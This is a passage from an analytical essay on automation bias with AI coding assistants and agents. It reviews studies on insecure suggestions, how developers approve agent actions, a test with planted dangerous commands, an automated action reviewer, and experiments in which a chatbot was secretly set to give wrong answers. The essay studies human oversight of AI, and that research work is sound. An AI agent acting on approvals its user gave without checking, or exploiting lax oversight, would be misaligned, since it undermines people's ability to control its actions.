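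The last difference is nearly inevitable, since people without AI have few suggestions to evaluate. The researchers also didn't assign the groups at random. They put people who had rarely or never programmed with AI in the group without it. Still, the pattern fits "Trust but Verify", a theme that Wu, Li and colleagues drew from their interviews. These programmers verified the code more by running it than by reading it, which finds crashes but not a weak password hash.

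It didn't always find ordinary mistakes either. Nobody without AI finished every step of their task. Of the 62 people with AI, 32 did, but only 10 got every step right.

### How much programmers keep, and how long they spend checking

Programmers reject most of what an assistant offers. In Perry's experiment, people with no security experience copied about 25% of the assistant's outputs on the database task, 5% on the file task, and none on the C task. These figures make participants look more selective than they were, because they asked the assistant for help 4.6 times per task on average. Someone who rejects three answers and submits the fourth has copied only 25% of the outputs, even though the AI wrote the entire solution.

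In Sandoval's experiment, programmers edited just over half of the AI code they kept. Exact copies of suggestions made up 16% of the final code, and edited suggestions made up another 18%. But the edited suggestions contained 20% of the flaws, so editing doesn't seem to have made them safer. Students changed variable names, for example, and left the flaw in place. The edit rate would therefore overstate how well they had checked the code, just as the low edit rate in the British study didn't prove that writers had been careless.

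*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that programmers using Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they accept whatever appears, although time spent on a suggestion doesn't show that they understood it.

Checking can use up the time that an assistant saves. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, yet they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

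The slowdown may not apply to newer tools. METR reported on its website in 2026 that a follow-up had failed to give a reliable estimate, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks they might have had to do without it. METR thought the tools probably helped developers more by then than in early 2025. The developers' overestimate of their own speed is more relevant here than the slowdown. Perry's participants similarly overrated the security of their code, so a programmer's own impression is poor evidence that an assistant is helping.

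### When nobody asks for secure code

The assistants in the two security experiments date from 2022, and models have improved a great deal since. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that security can still depend on whether someone asks for it. The researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose from three tasks that each contained a security problem but did not mention security.

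One task was to let users of a website update their profiles. For one engineer, the model wrote code that took the user's identity from the submitted form instead of from the login, so anyone could change someone else's profile by entering a different ID number. She noticed the flaw immediately. Another engineer, on a different task, asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and the answer included a kind of attack he hadn't thought of. The other 12 engineers either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

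The participants had all just discussed security in an interview, but according to one passage of the paper, none of them mentioned it in their first request to the model. Another passage implies that two did. Years of experience didn't predict who would catch a flaw. One engineer who was happy with the result said he wouldn't have been happy with it at work, so the low stakes may partly explain these findings. The study is too small to show how often current models write insecure code.

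Older tests had already shown that asking for secure code helps. In *You still have to study* (2024), up to 65% of the code from one assistant was insecure at first, but several assistants could correct most of their mistakes when told to make the code secure. Even a detailed request isn't always enough. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) describes a small test in which ChatGPT wrote five programs from a list of eight requirements for storing passwords safely. The programs met five of the requirements on average, and only one program met all eight.

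In 2025, Serafini and colleagues tested whether security prompts and warning messages change what developers do with insecure code. They manipulated ChatGPT's answers to include insecure suggestions, such as MD5. In their summary of the study, Bappy and colleagues report that developers often trusted these suggestions and failed to check them properly, but that security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. They mention no such benefit from the warning messages.

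This is more encouraging than the research on warnings about biased autocomplete. One likely reason is that a guideline about passwords, like the lesson in the flight simulator, gives people something specific to check.

People may also check code better when they know that an AI wrote it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people three Java programs in which Copilot had made mistakes, such as setting the colour of a lion's feathers. The half who were told that Copilot had written the code searched more and did better at finding and repairing the mistakes, but also reported a higher mental workload. The others often failed to realise that an AI had written it. All 28 knew that their task was to check and repair the code, so the result may not apply to someone who is trying to finish a feature.

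### Learning a library while an assistant writes the code

A programmer has to recognise a flaw before she can correct it, so it matters whether she still learns when an assistant writes her code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in a randomised trial published in 2026. Fifty-two software engineers had to complete a task with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

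Engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an assistant.

Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Engineers who had it write the code, or kept asking it to fix their errors, scored badly. Those who asked it about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored well, as did those who generated code and then asked for explanations until they understood it. But the engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The trial also tested people right after a single task, and someone who uses the library for months may catch up.

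Understanding affects whether checking is worth the effort. The earlier comparison of an error's expected cost, p × L, with the time a check takes, c, assumed that the check always finds the error. If the programmer finds it only with probability d, the check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Suppose one suggestion in ten is wrong, an error wastes 300 minutes, and reading the code carefully takes 20. A programmer who knows the library and finds 90% of errors spends 20 minutes reading to save 27 on average, so she should read the code. One who finds only half of them saves 15 minutes and is better off not reading. Accepting the code is sensible for her by this measure, but she learns less about the library, so she is no better at finding errors next time and careful reading still takes more time than it saves. The same calculation can mislead a programmer about security, because most of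 the harm from a stolen password list falls on the people whose passwords it contains.

Companies usually have a second programmer review code before they use it, but she didn't write it either. If the first programmer accepted it without understanding it, nobody can explain to her why it works as it does. An AI assistant may not help her find the most serious faults. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

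## Coding agents and the approval of their actions

The programmer who used an assistant to build a repair website for tenants saw every suggestion before it entered her code. If she gives the same work to a coding agent, it searches and edits her files, runs commands and tests the result. It asks for her approval at only some of these steps. How well she supervises it depends on which steps require her approval and how closely she checks them before she agrees.

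### From request to merged change

Suppose she types, "Let tenants attach photos to a repair report." The table follows an invented but ordinary session.

| Step | What the agent settles by itself | What it asks her |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project | Which files to read and which to ignore | Nothing |
| Write a plan | Where to store the photos, and in what order to work | Whether to go ahead |
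| Install a library | Which image library to use, and which version | Whether it may run the installation command |
| Change six files | The size limit, the error messages, and a web address for each photo that ends in 1, 2, 3 and so on | Nothing, because she allowed edits at the start |
| Write and run tests | Which cases to test (a small photo and one that is too large) | Whether it may run the tests |
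| Open a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review | What the description mentions | Whether it may upload the changes |

A colleague then reads the pull request and merges it into the main version of the website.

The programmer answered four questions, none of them about the photos' web addresses. Any tenant can now see photos of a neighbour's kitchen by changing the number at the end of an address. The agent wrote no test for this, so the tests pass. The colleague could find the flaw in the six changed files, but only if he thought to ask who is allowed to open a photo.

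Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of how people and agents divide such decisions. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the user wrote a prompt and the agent took about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to build it, such as which files to change and what code to write.

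A language model read the transcripts, listed the decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. The list could easily omit choices that nobody put into words, like the numbered addresses, so the agent's true share of the decisions may be higher.

### A plan, a command and a set of files

A programmer using autocomplete reviews a line or a few lines at a time, while one using an agent may review a plan before the work starts, single actions during it, and a set of changed files at the end. Claude Code wrote about 2,400 words per turn on average, or nearly 10,000 in a session of four turns. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's, so experts also had more to review.

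A programmer can read the changed files at any time, and a display called a diff marks every added and removed line. The agent's actions are harder to judge. Wu and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. The programmer has to predict an action's effect before approving it, often in the middle of other work.

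Two controlled studies suggest that coding agents reduce developers' effort, but with drawbacks. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, compared two versions of GitHub Copilot, one that answers questions and one that acts as an agent, with 24 developers who were getting to know existing code. The agent cut the average time per task by 61.7% and the reported workload by 57.4%, but the code was not significantly more correct. The developers also moved from working with the tool to watching it. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, likewise found that agents reduced the effort of finishing a task, but that users had trouble understanding what the agents did.

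### Where developers refuse autonomy

Maes predicted in 1997 that overloaded people would delegate to software, and developers now do, but most of them want to make the final decision. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers into five levels of AI autonomy. At the first level, AI has no part. At the second it only makes suggestions, and at the third it does the work, but the developer must approve the result before it takes effect. At the fourth it goes ahead unless the developer stops it, and at the fifth it acts on its own.

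In 74% of the answers, the developer would go no further than the third level, which is close to the fifth of Sheridan's ten steps. Another 10% accepted the fourth level, and 16% accepted the fifth. Three language models sorted the answers by fixed rules, and two researchers who coded a sample themselves closely agreed with the models.

How much autonomy developers would accept depended on the kind of work. Compared with writing code, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 67% higher for testing, code review and security, where many developers saw AI as an extra safeguard. The odds were 58% lower for design and planning, where mistakes are hard to reverse, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and talking to clients. Some developers didn't want AI involved in mentoring at all because they saw mentoring as a matter between people.

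Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Those who saw a task as part of who they were, often because they enjoyed it, were less willing to give up the final decision, while those who found it demanding were more willing. These effects are small. If a developer had a 50% chance of letting AI produce the work, a rise of one standard deviation in accountability would lower it to about 45%.

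Choudhuri and colleagues asked about developers' preferences at one company that encourages the use of AI. A developer who insists on approving an agent's actions may still approve them without checking them.

### How developers approve actions

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, in 25 countries but mostly in the United States. They asked how often each person approved seven kinds of action without close review. 21% often or very often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files this way, and 36% did so for connecting to the internet or to outside tools. 64% often approved at least one of the seven kinds without close review. That figure is less worrying than it may seem, because it includes anyone who often approves internet searches this way but inspects everything else.

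Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to skip close review for four of the riskier kinds of action, such as destructive commands and changes to a live system. Wu and colleagues think a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check.

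People who knew about the dangers weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more casually. People who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less care, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards.

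One possible explanation is that these people supervise in another way. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. According to the survey, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. The survey also cites *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) as finding that experienced developers plan with agents and supervise them closely.

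The most common reasons people gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. That may mean such commands are rare, or that people don't notice them.

The amount of code to review is part of the problem. In the survey, 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the code agents write, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what the agent had done. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the supervision tasks very or extremely demanding.

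These findings are self-reported. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is also reasonable, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the survey describes a habit but can't show how many mistakes it leads to.

The two surveys' findings about what determines autonomy seem to conflict. Among the Microsoft developers, the kind of work made a clear difference. In the later survey, it explained only about 2% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave their agents, while differences between people explained about 28%. Perhaps people distinguish more between kinds of work when they describe what they would accept than when they use an agent whose permissions apply to a whole session.

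### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Usage records avoid the problems of self-report. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

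Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. It may be right, but people who read every request could produce the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. One programmer reads them all and refuses the 20 harmful ones, along with 10 harmless ones that look odd. Another refuses 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97%, but the second programmer lets through about 19 of the 20 harmful requests.

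In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, G the approval rate for harmless ones and B the approval rate for harmful ones, the overall approval rate is

(1 − h) × G + h × B

When h is small, B hardly affects the overall approval rate. If 2% of requests are harmful and a user approves every harmless one, her overall rate is 98% if she rejects all the harmful ones and 100% if she rejects none. So the better an agent's proposals are, the less its overall approval rate reveals about the person approving them, and only B can show whether she would stop a harmful one.

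Estimating B requires planting bad requests, as Skitka planted wrong directives in the cockpit. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%) and approved it the other 86.4% of the time.

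This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%, but it still has weaknesses. Having no code of their own to lose may have made the testers careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. Some may also have read the command without understanding what it would do, which is a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias.

The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers' attention may have flagged, but unless the vendor randomized when it showed the dangerous command, the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

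Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, since it used the result to defend changing its product so that a second program, called auto mode, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans since 14 August 2026. In the company's test, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused six of the 116 it allowed. On these figures, a person who checked only the commands auto mode allowed would have stopped very few of them, though she would also have had far fewer requests to review and might have read them more closely.

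Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Here too the rate alone proves little, because plans may be wrong more often than commands, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a change. But it fits the survey, in which people stepped in mainly when an agent had misunderstood them. The programmer can compare a plan with what she wants the website to do, but she may have no such standard for an installation command.

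### Reviews before and after agents arrived

The colleague who reviews a programmer's pull request is the last person able to stop a bad change. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied whether reviewers become complacent once agents start contributing. The data came from *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' work on the code-hosting site GitHub. Awan compared the behaviour of 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived, using 11 measures.

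After agents arrived, developers reviewed faster, in less detail and more permissively, which is consistent with the complacency theory. But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active, and their reviews changed in the same way.

The comparison of the two groups is a difference-in-differences design. It estimates the effect of agents as

(agent group after − agent group before) − (control group after − control group before)

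Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers in the agent group approved 40% of pull requests without comment before agents arrived and 55% afterwards, while the share in the control group rose from 42% to 56%. Someone studying only the agent group would attribute the rise of 15 percentage points to agents. The control group's 14-point rise indicates that all but one point of that increase would have happened without them.

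On this comparison, agents had their clearest effect on documentation, with pull request descriptions becoming 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing improved by smaller amounts, and coding effort stayed stable. Awan found no evidence that developers did less productive work once they had agents.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that agents make reviewers careless, and it corrects an error that a simple before-and-after study would have contained. However, the design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents, which nobody can observe. If a team adopted agents and a stricter testing policy in the same month, the estimated effect of the agents would include the effect of the policy.

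AI may also have affected the control group. Developers in a repository without agent activity may still ask a chatbot about the code they are reviewing, or expect a contributor to have checked it with one. If AI has made reviewers everywhere more permissive, the calculation subtracts that effect along with the general trend. So the study is good evidence that the start of agent activity in a project didn't loosen its reviews much, but weaker evidence that AI has nothing to do with the trend.

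It is also unclear whether longer descriptions help the reviewer. Language models write them easily, and a long description may save her effort or give her more to skim. Either kind could omit the numbered photo addresses.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

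He and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, but their developers started using AI at different times. They therefore compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. They had enough data to do this for 564 developers. In their main estimate, AI raised output by about 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the doubling reflects changes across the whole company, some of which AI may also have caused.

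Developers' output had been flat before they started using AI, which supports the method's assumption. The researchers checked whether developers had merely split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. They couldn't rule out every other change in habit that began the day a developer started using AI. Stricter versions of the calculation also gave much smaller effects.

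The company merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% at the end. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but the share it didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Reverts per developer increased, but more slowly than pull requests as a whole.

Code review changed much more. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

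| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI program reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without a word.

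This may be automation bias, with people trusting the AI reviewer to have looked, but some of the evidence points the other way. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other work, after the researchers adjusted for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers with twice the work may have had less time for each item. There was also no second company to compare with, and reviews in Awan's control group had become more permissive without agents.

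The merge rate is an approval rate too, so it can't show how many bad changes got through. Reverts are a better measure, since each one undoes a change somebody had accepted, but they count only the faults people notice. A fault that appears only when a tenant changes the number at the end of a photo's web address might go unnoticed for a year. To find out what its reviewers miss, the company could slip known faults into some pull requests, count how many they approve, and remove the faults before the code reaches customers.

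## Whether the cases show a difference in kind

A company that planted faults in its own pull requests would be testing programmers as Skitka tested students in the flight simulator. Researchers have run similar experiments on several kinds of software, and the table compares these with the other cases. "Fixed" options come from a set somebody made in advance, and "generated" options are newly composed.

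| Case | Who originates the content | Options | Independent check | Did expertise protect people? | Did warnings help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit aid | The aid | Fixed | Gauges that were never wrong | Not tested | Orders to check didn't; a short lesson reduced commission errors |
| Prescribing alerts | The student; the software flags | Fixed | A drug reference | Not tested | Everyone had a warning, and errors were still common |
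| Mammogram ratings | The aid | Fixed | Only the image | Partly | Not tested |
| ChatGPT diagnoses | The model | Generated | Usual references, no answer key | Not tested | Ratings of each answer helped |
| Spelling and grammar checkers | The writer; the software flags | Mostly fixed | A dictionary and the writer's own meaning | No | Not tested |
| Opinionated autocomplete | Writer and model | Generated | None for the opinion itself | Not tested | No reliable effect |
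| AI-drafted paragraphs | Mostly the model | Generated | The writer's notes, but nothing for readers' impressions | Not tested | No measurable effect |
| Code suggestions | Programmer and model | Generated | Tests, which miss many security flaws | Knowing the specific flaw seemed to; years of experience didn't | Security guidelines did |
| Coding agents | Mostly the agent | Generated | Tests and diffs for code, little for commands | Not tested | Not tested |

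Most of the software in the upper rows flags or rates something, while the software in the lower rows mostly composes text or code. The last two columns show no matching change. Experienced radiologists were only partly protected from wrong ratings, and strong writers lost their advantage when they used a checker that contained no language model. General reminders failed in the cockpit and with autocomplete, but specific guidance helped in the cockpit and with code. The newer software clearly does something new, but it isn't clear that people go wrong with it in a new way. The comparison is rough, because each row involves different people and tasks, and many cells are empty.

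### Arguments that AI is not a tool

One argument for a difference in kind is that a language model isn't software in the ordinary sense. Programmers decide in advance what ordinary software should do, test it, and correct the faulty code when it fails. A language model has no specification that lists the right outputs. If it behaves badly, its developers train it further or change the instructions it receives.

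The missing specification also affects users, who have nothing to check the output against. But developers were building software from examples long before language models, as Horvitz did with LookOut. The cockpit aid followed a script, and students still relied on it too much. How developers build a program therefore doesn't determine how people will use it.

In *Just a metatool?*, Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, defines a tool as something a person uses in an organised way to change something else. He counts a dish sponge as a tool but a dishwasher as an appliance, because the machine manages the washing. With generative AI, he argues, the prompt is the tool and the AI does the work, often using its own tools, such as web crawlers and programming libraries. He calls the AI a "metatool", and his main worry is that the word "tool" leads people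 to overestimate their own part in the result.

That worry fits the tenant, who approved a deadline she hadn't thought of. But Dron's examples put the dividing line well before language models. The dishwasher is already past it, as are Amazon's and Google's search engines, which he thinks often serve the companies better than the user. He accepts a search for a file on one's own computer as a tool, because its results should be entirely determinate. This is close to the distinction between a compiler and the tenant's assistant, since something independent of the software determines whether the right file appeared. That distinction separates some old programs from each other, as well as old programs from new ones.

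L. M. Sacasas (2026) argues more broadly in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* that a person can put a tool down, but AI is an environment that changes her judgement while she believes she is using it carefully. He thinks care may make things worse by giving her false confidence. Some of his evidence is anecdotal, such as a report from a reader at a 600,000-person company that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. The autocomplete experiments support him better, because some participants read each suggestion closely, rejected what they disagreed with, and still wrote about the assistant's topics.

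However, Sacasas says the same of smartphones, social media and electronic media in general, so his argument makes AI part of an older change. He recommends training people's perception, but one reader of The Convivial Society, the newsletter that published the essay, questioned what training could achieve if technology deforms even the most disciplined users. The evidence on errors is more encouraging than the essay, since Skitka's students made fewer errors when they expected to be held accountable for their accuracy, but nobody has shown the same for opinions.

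### Arguments for continuity

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that earlier programs were tools, whereas AI is a worker that uses tools. Tim O'Reilly (2025), in *Jet Planes for the Mind*, replies that complex software has long been both. Amazon's website, for example, finds and compares products, calls one program to calculate tax and another to take payment, and sends instructions to warehouse robots and delivery drivers. O'Reilly also points out that earlier software saved people enormous amounts of time. He wrote his first book on a typewriter and had to retype all of it several times, and he thinks word processing may have saved him as much work as AI now saves programmers.

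The Amazon example shows that software was using tools and replacing human labour before language models. The typewriter is a weaker comparison, because a word processor saved O'Reilly from retyping, but he still wrote every sentence. He concedes that Amazon follows predetermined paths, while AI can handle more novel situations. He also stresses that a person still decides what AI should work on, and that AI makes only limited decisions about how to do it. But choosing the tenant's deadline was a decision about how to do the work, and Claude Code users left about 80% of such decisions to the agent.

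O'Reilly asked Claude whether it was a worker or a tool, and Claude answered that it never initiates anything. A model's description of itself is weak evidence. Even if this one is true, it wouldn't settle the matter, because software can determine a result without wanting anything.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 gives more limited support for continuity with earlier tools. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it warns that people may over-rely on AI outputs even when the outputs are wrong, and it uses the established term for this, automation bias. Computer Weekly reports that it also predicts that reliance on AI tools will weaken memory and critical thinking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies another established idea, the "irony of automation", to coding agents and similar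 systems. As a machine takes over more of a task, people get less practice in the skills they need to supervise it.

An old name doesn't prove that the cause is the same, though. The paper on agents also lists several new names, including "cognitive debt" and "cognitive surrender". The researchers who proposed "cognitive surrender" argue that automation bias alone can't explain what they found.

### Experiments on cognitive surrender

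Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone gives a tool part of a task, such as a sum, and keeps thinking about the rest.

Three experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

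In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each puzzle. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with ChatGPT solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they received a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

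These figures give a break-even reliability, as the prescribing figures did:

(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 36%

ChatGPT was right about half the time, so people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than people working alone. Their confidence rose from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, a larger increase than in their scores.

The 79.8% also overstates how much harm the wrong answers did. ChatGPT gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of themselves, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents would count as following it. Access to wrong answers reduced the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 percentage points. If this loss came only from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted ChatGPT, it was about 27 points on those puzzles (14.3 / 0.528), or about a third of the 79.8%. So in about two thirds of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they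 would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered scores but hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without the limit). In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and got immediate feedback on whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither the money nor the feedback. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't show which helped.

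### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people admitted that they had no answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports their five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six difficult questions about films, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

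| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, advice on request (first experiment) | 36% | 6% |
| Declined to answer, advice shown automatically (last experiment) | 35% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence out of 100, no money at stake | 29.6 | 75.9 |

The abstract's claim that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the group with money at stake (37.7 against 73.5), but without money at stake confidence was about two and a half times as high. The AI also did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, because the share of correct answers fell. Some people must therefore have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

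People with money at stake earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the experiments that let them choose whether to ask for advice, they asked less often. In the last experiment, which didn't give them that choice, they answered 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 7% when no money was at stake. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but the results didn't support this.

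Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because it was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. If someone thinks an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns her on average

p × 10 − (1 − p) × 10 cents

which is positive whenever p is above 50%. A person who believes that AI usually gets film questions right should therefore answer. The belief isn't absurd either, since the newer models that the researchers tried were frequently correct on all but the hardest question. The participants' mistake was to trust this particular model too much, and they had little evidence about it.

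The experiments also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a friend or a website. A plausible answer from any source might make people less willing to say "I don't know".

### Whether surrender differs from automation bias

Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission and commission, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. That description of automation bias is too narrow. Mosier defines it as a way of thinking that results in those errors, and adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny fits that definition well.

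Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender doesn't separate the two either. It counts the cases in which someone consulted the AI, received a wrong answer and followed it, which was 73.2% across the three experiments. Skitka would have called most of these commission errors. The count includes people who thought hard and reached the same wrong answer, although they hadn't surrendered by the paper's own definition. People who rejected the AI's answer and solved the puzzle count as offloading, although they did the work themselves.

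The factors that changed people's behaviour were also familiar. People who trusted AI more followed it more, and rewards and feedback made people more selective. Marcoccia and colleagues compare the effect of money in their experiments with Skitka's finding on accountability.

Shaw and Nave also suggest that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own, which would go beyond ordinary automation bias. But the study measured participants' confidence, not whether they thought the reasoning was their own. Researchers could test the idea by asking participants a week later to explain each answer and say where it came from. Another group could receive the same answers on a printed sheet, which would show whether conversing with an AI makes a difference.

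### Applying the three tests

Errors made with AI coding assistants still fit the familiar categories of commission and omission. A programmer who accepts the MD5 password store makes a commission error if a reliable guide was available, and one who misses the open photo addresses because no test failed makes an omission error. A coding agent gives programmers more opportunities to make both kinds of error.

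Writing assistants can have two effects that an alarm can't. A writer can approve a draft that gives strangers a false idea of how extreme her politics are, and she can change her own opinion after carefully reading one-sided suggestions. A spelling checker can make its user seem better educated by removing her mistakes, but it doesn't supply political arguments. By this test, the false impression is a new error, at least compared with those involving alarms and checkers. The changed opinion is harder to classify because it may not be an error.

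Both effects are new mainly in software, since human ghostwriters and advisers have always been able to produce them. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people trusted human advisers more than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas.

A new cause of errors would also suggest a difference in kind, as would the failure of remedies that worked on older tools. So far, the better remedies seem to carry over. Rewards and feedback helped with the puzzles, as accountability had in the cockpit, and security guidelines helped with code, as Skitka's lesson had with commission errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which looks for automation bias in language models that use a security tool, cites two more remedies from research on people. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance,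 as do explanations when checking an answer is easier than working it out.

Warnings about biased autocomplete failed, but the word "Verify" had also failed in the cockpit, so the failure of the warnings isn't evidence of a new cause. A better test would use a remedy that has worked before, such as telling writers that they will have to defend their essays to someone. Having writers settle their opinions before they use the assistant may not be enough, since people who had stated their opinions weeks earlier still moved towards the assistant's side. Feedback can't work as it did with the puzzles, because nobody can tell a writer that her opinion on fracking was incorrect.

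The remaining test is whether the software's output shapes what the user wants. Randomised experiments show this most clearly for opinionated autocomplete. A coding agent may have a similar effect. The programmer knows that she wants tenants to attach photos, but she may have no view on the size limit until she sees the agent's. This is only a plausible guess, because none of the coding experiments tested whether comparable programmers wanted different things after seeing different designs.

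Some older software might also pass this test. A music recommender such as HOMR could make someone want to hear a band she hadn't known about. But it gave her the band's name, and she could check the recommendation by listening, whereas autocomplete gives her a reason for an opinion, written into a sentence she then signs.

### When there is no right answer

The break-even formula applies only to tasks with a right answer, such as puzzles, diagnoses, and any part of a program that somebody can test.

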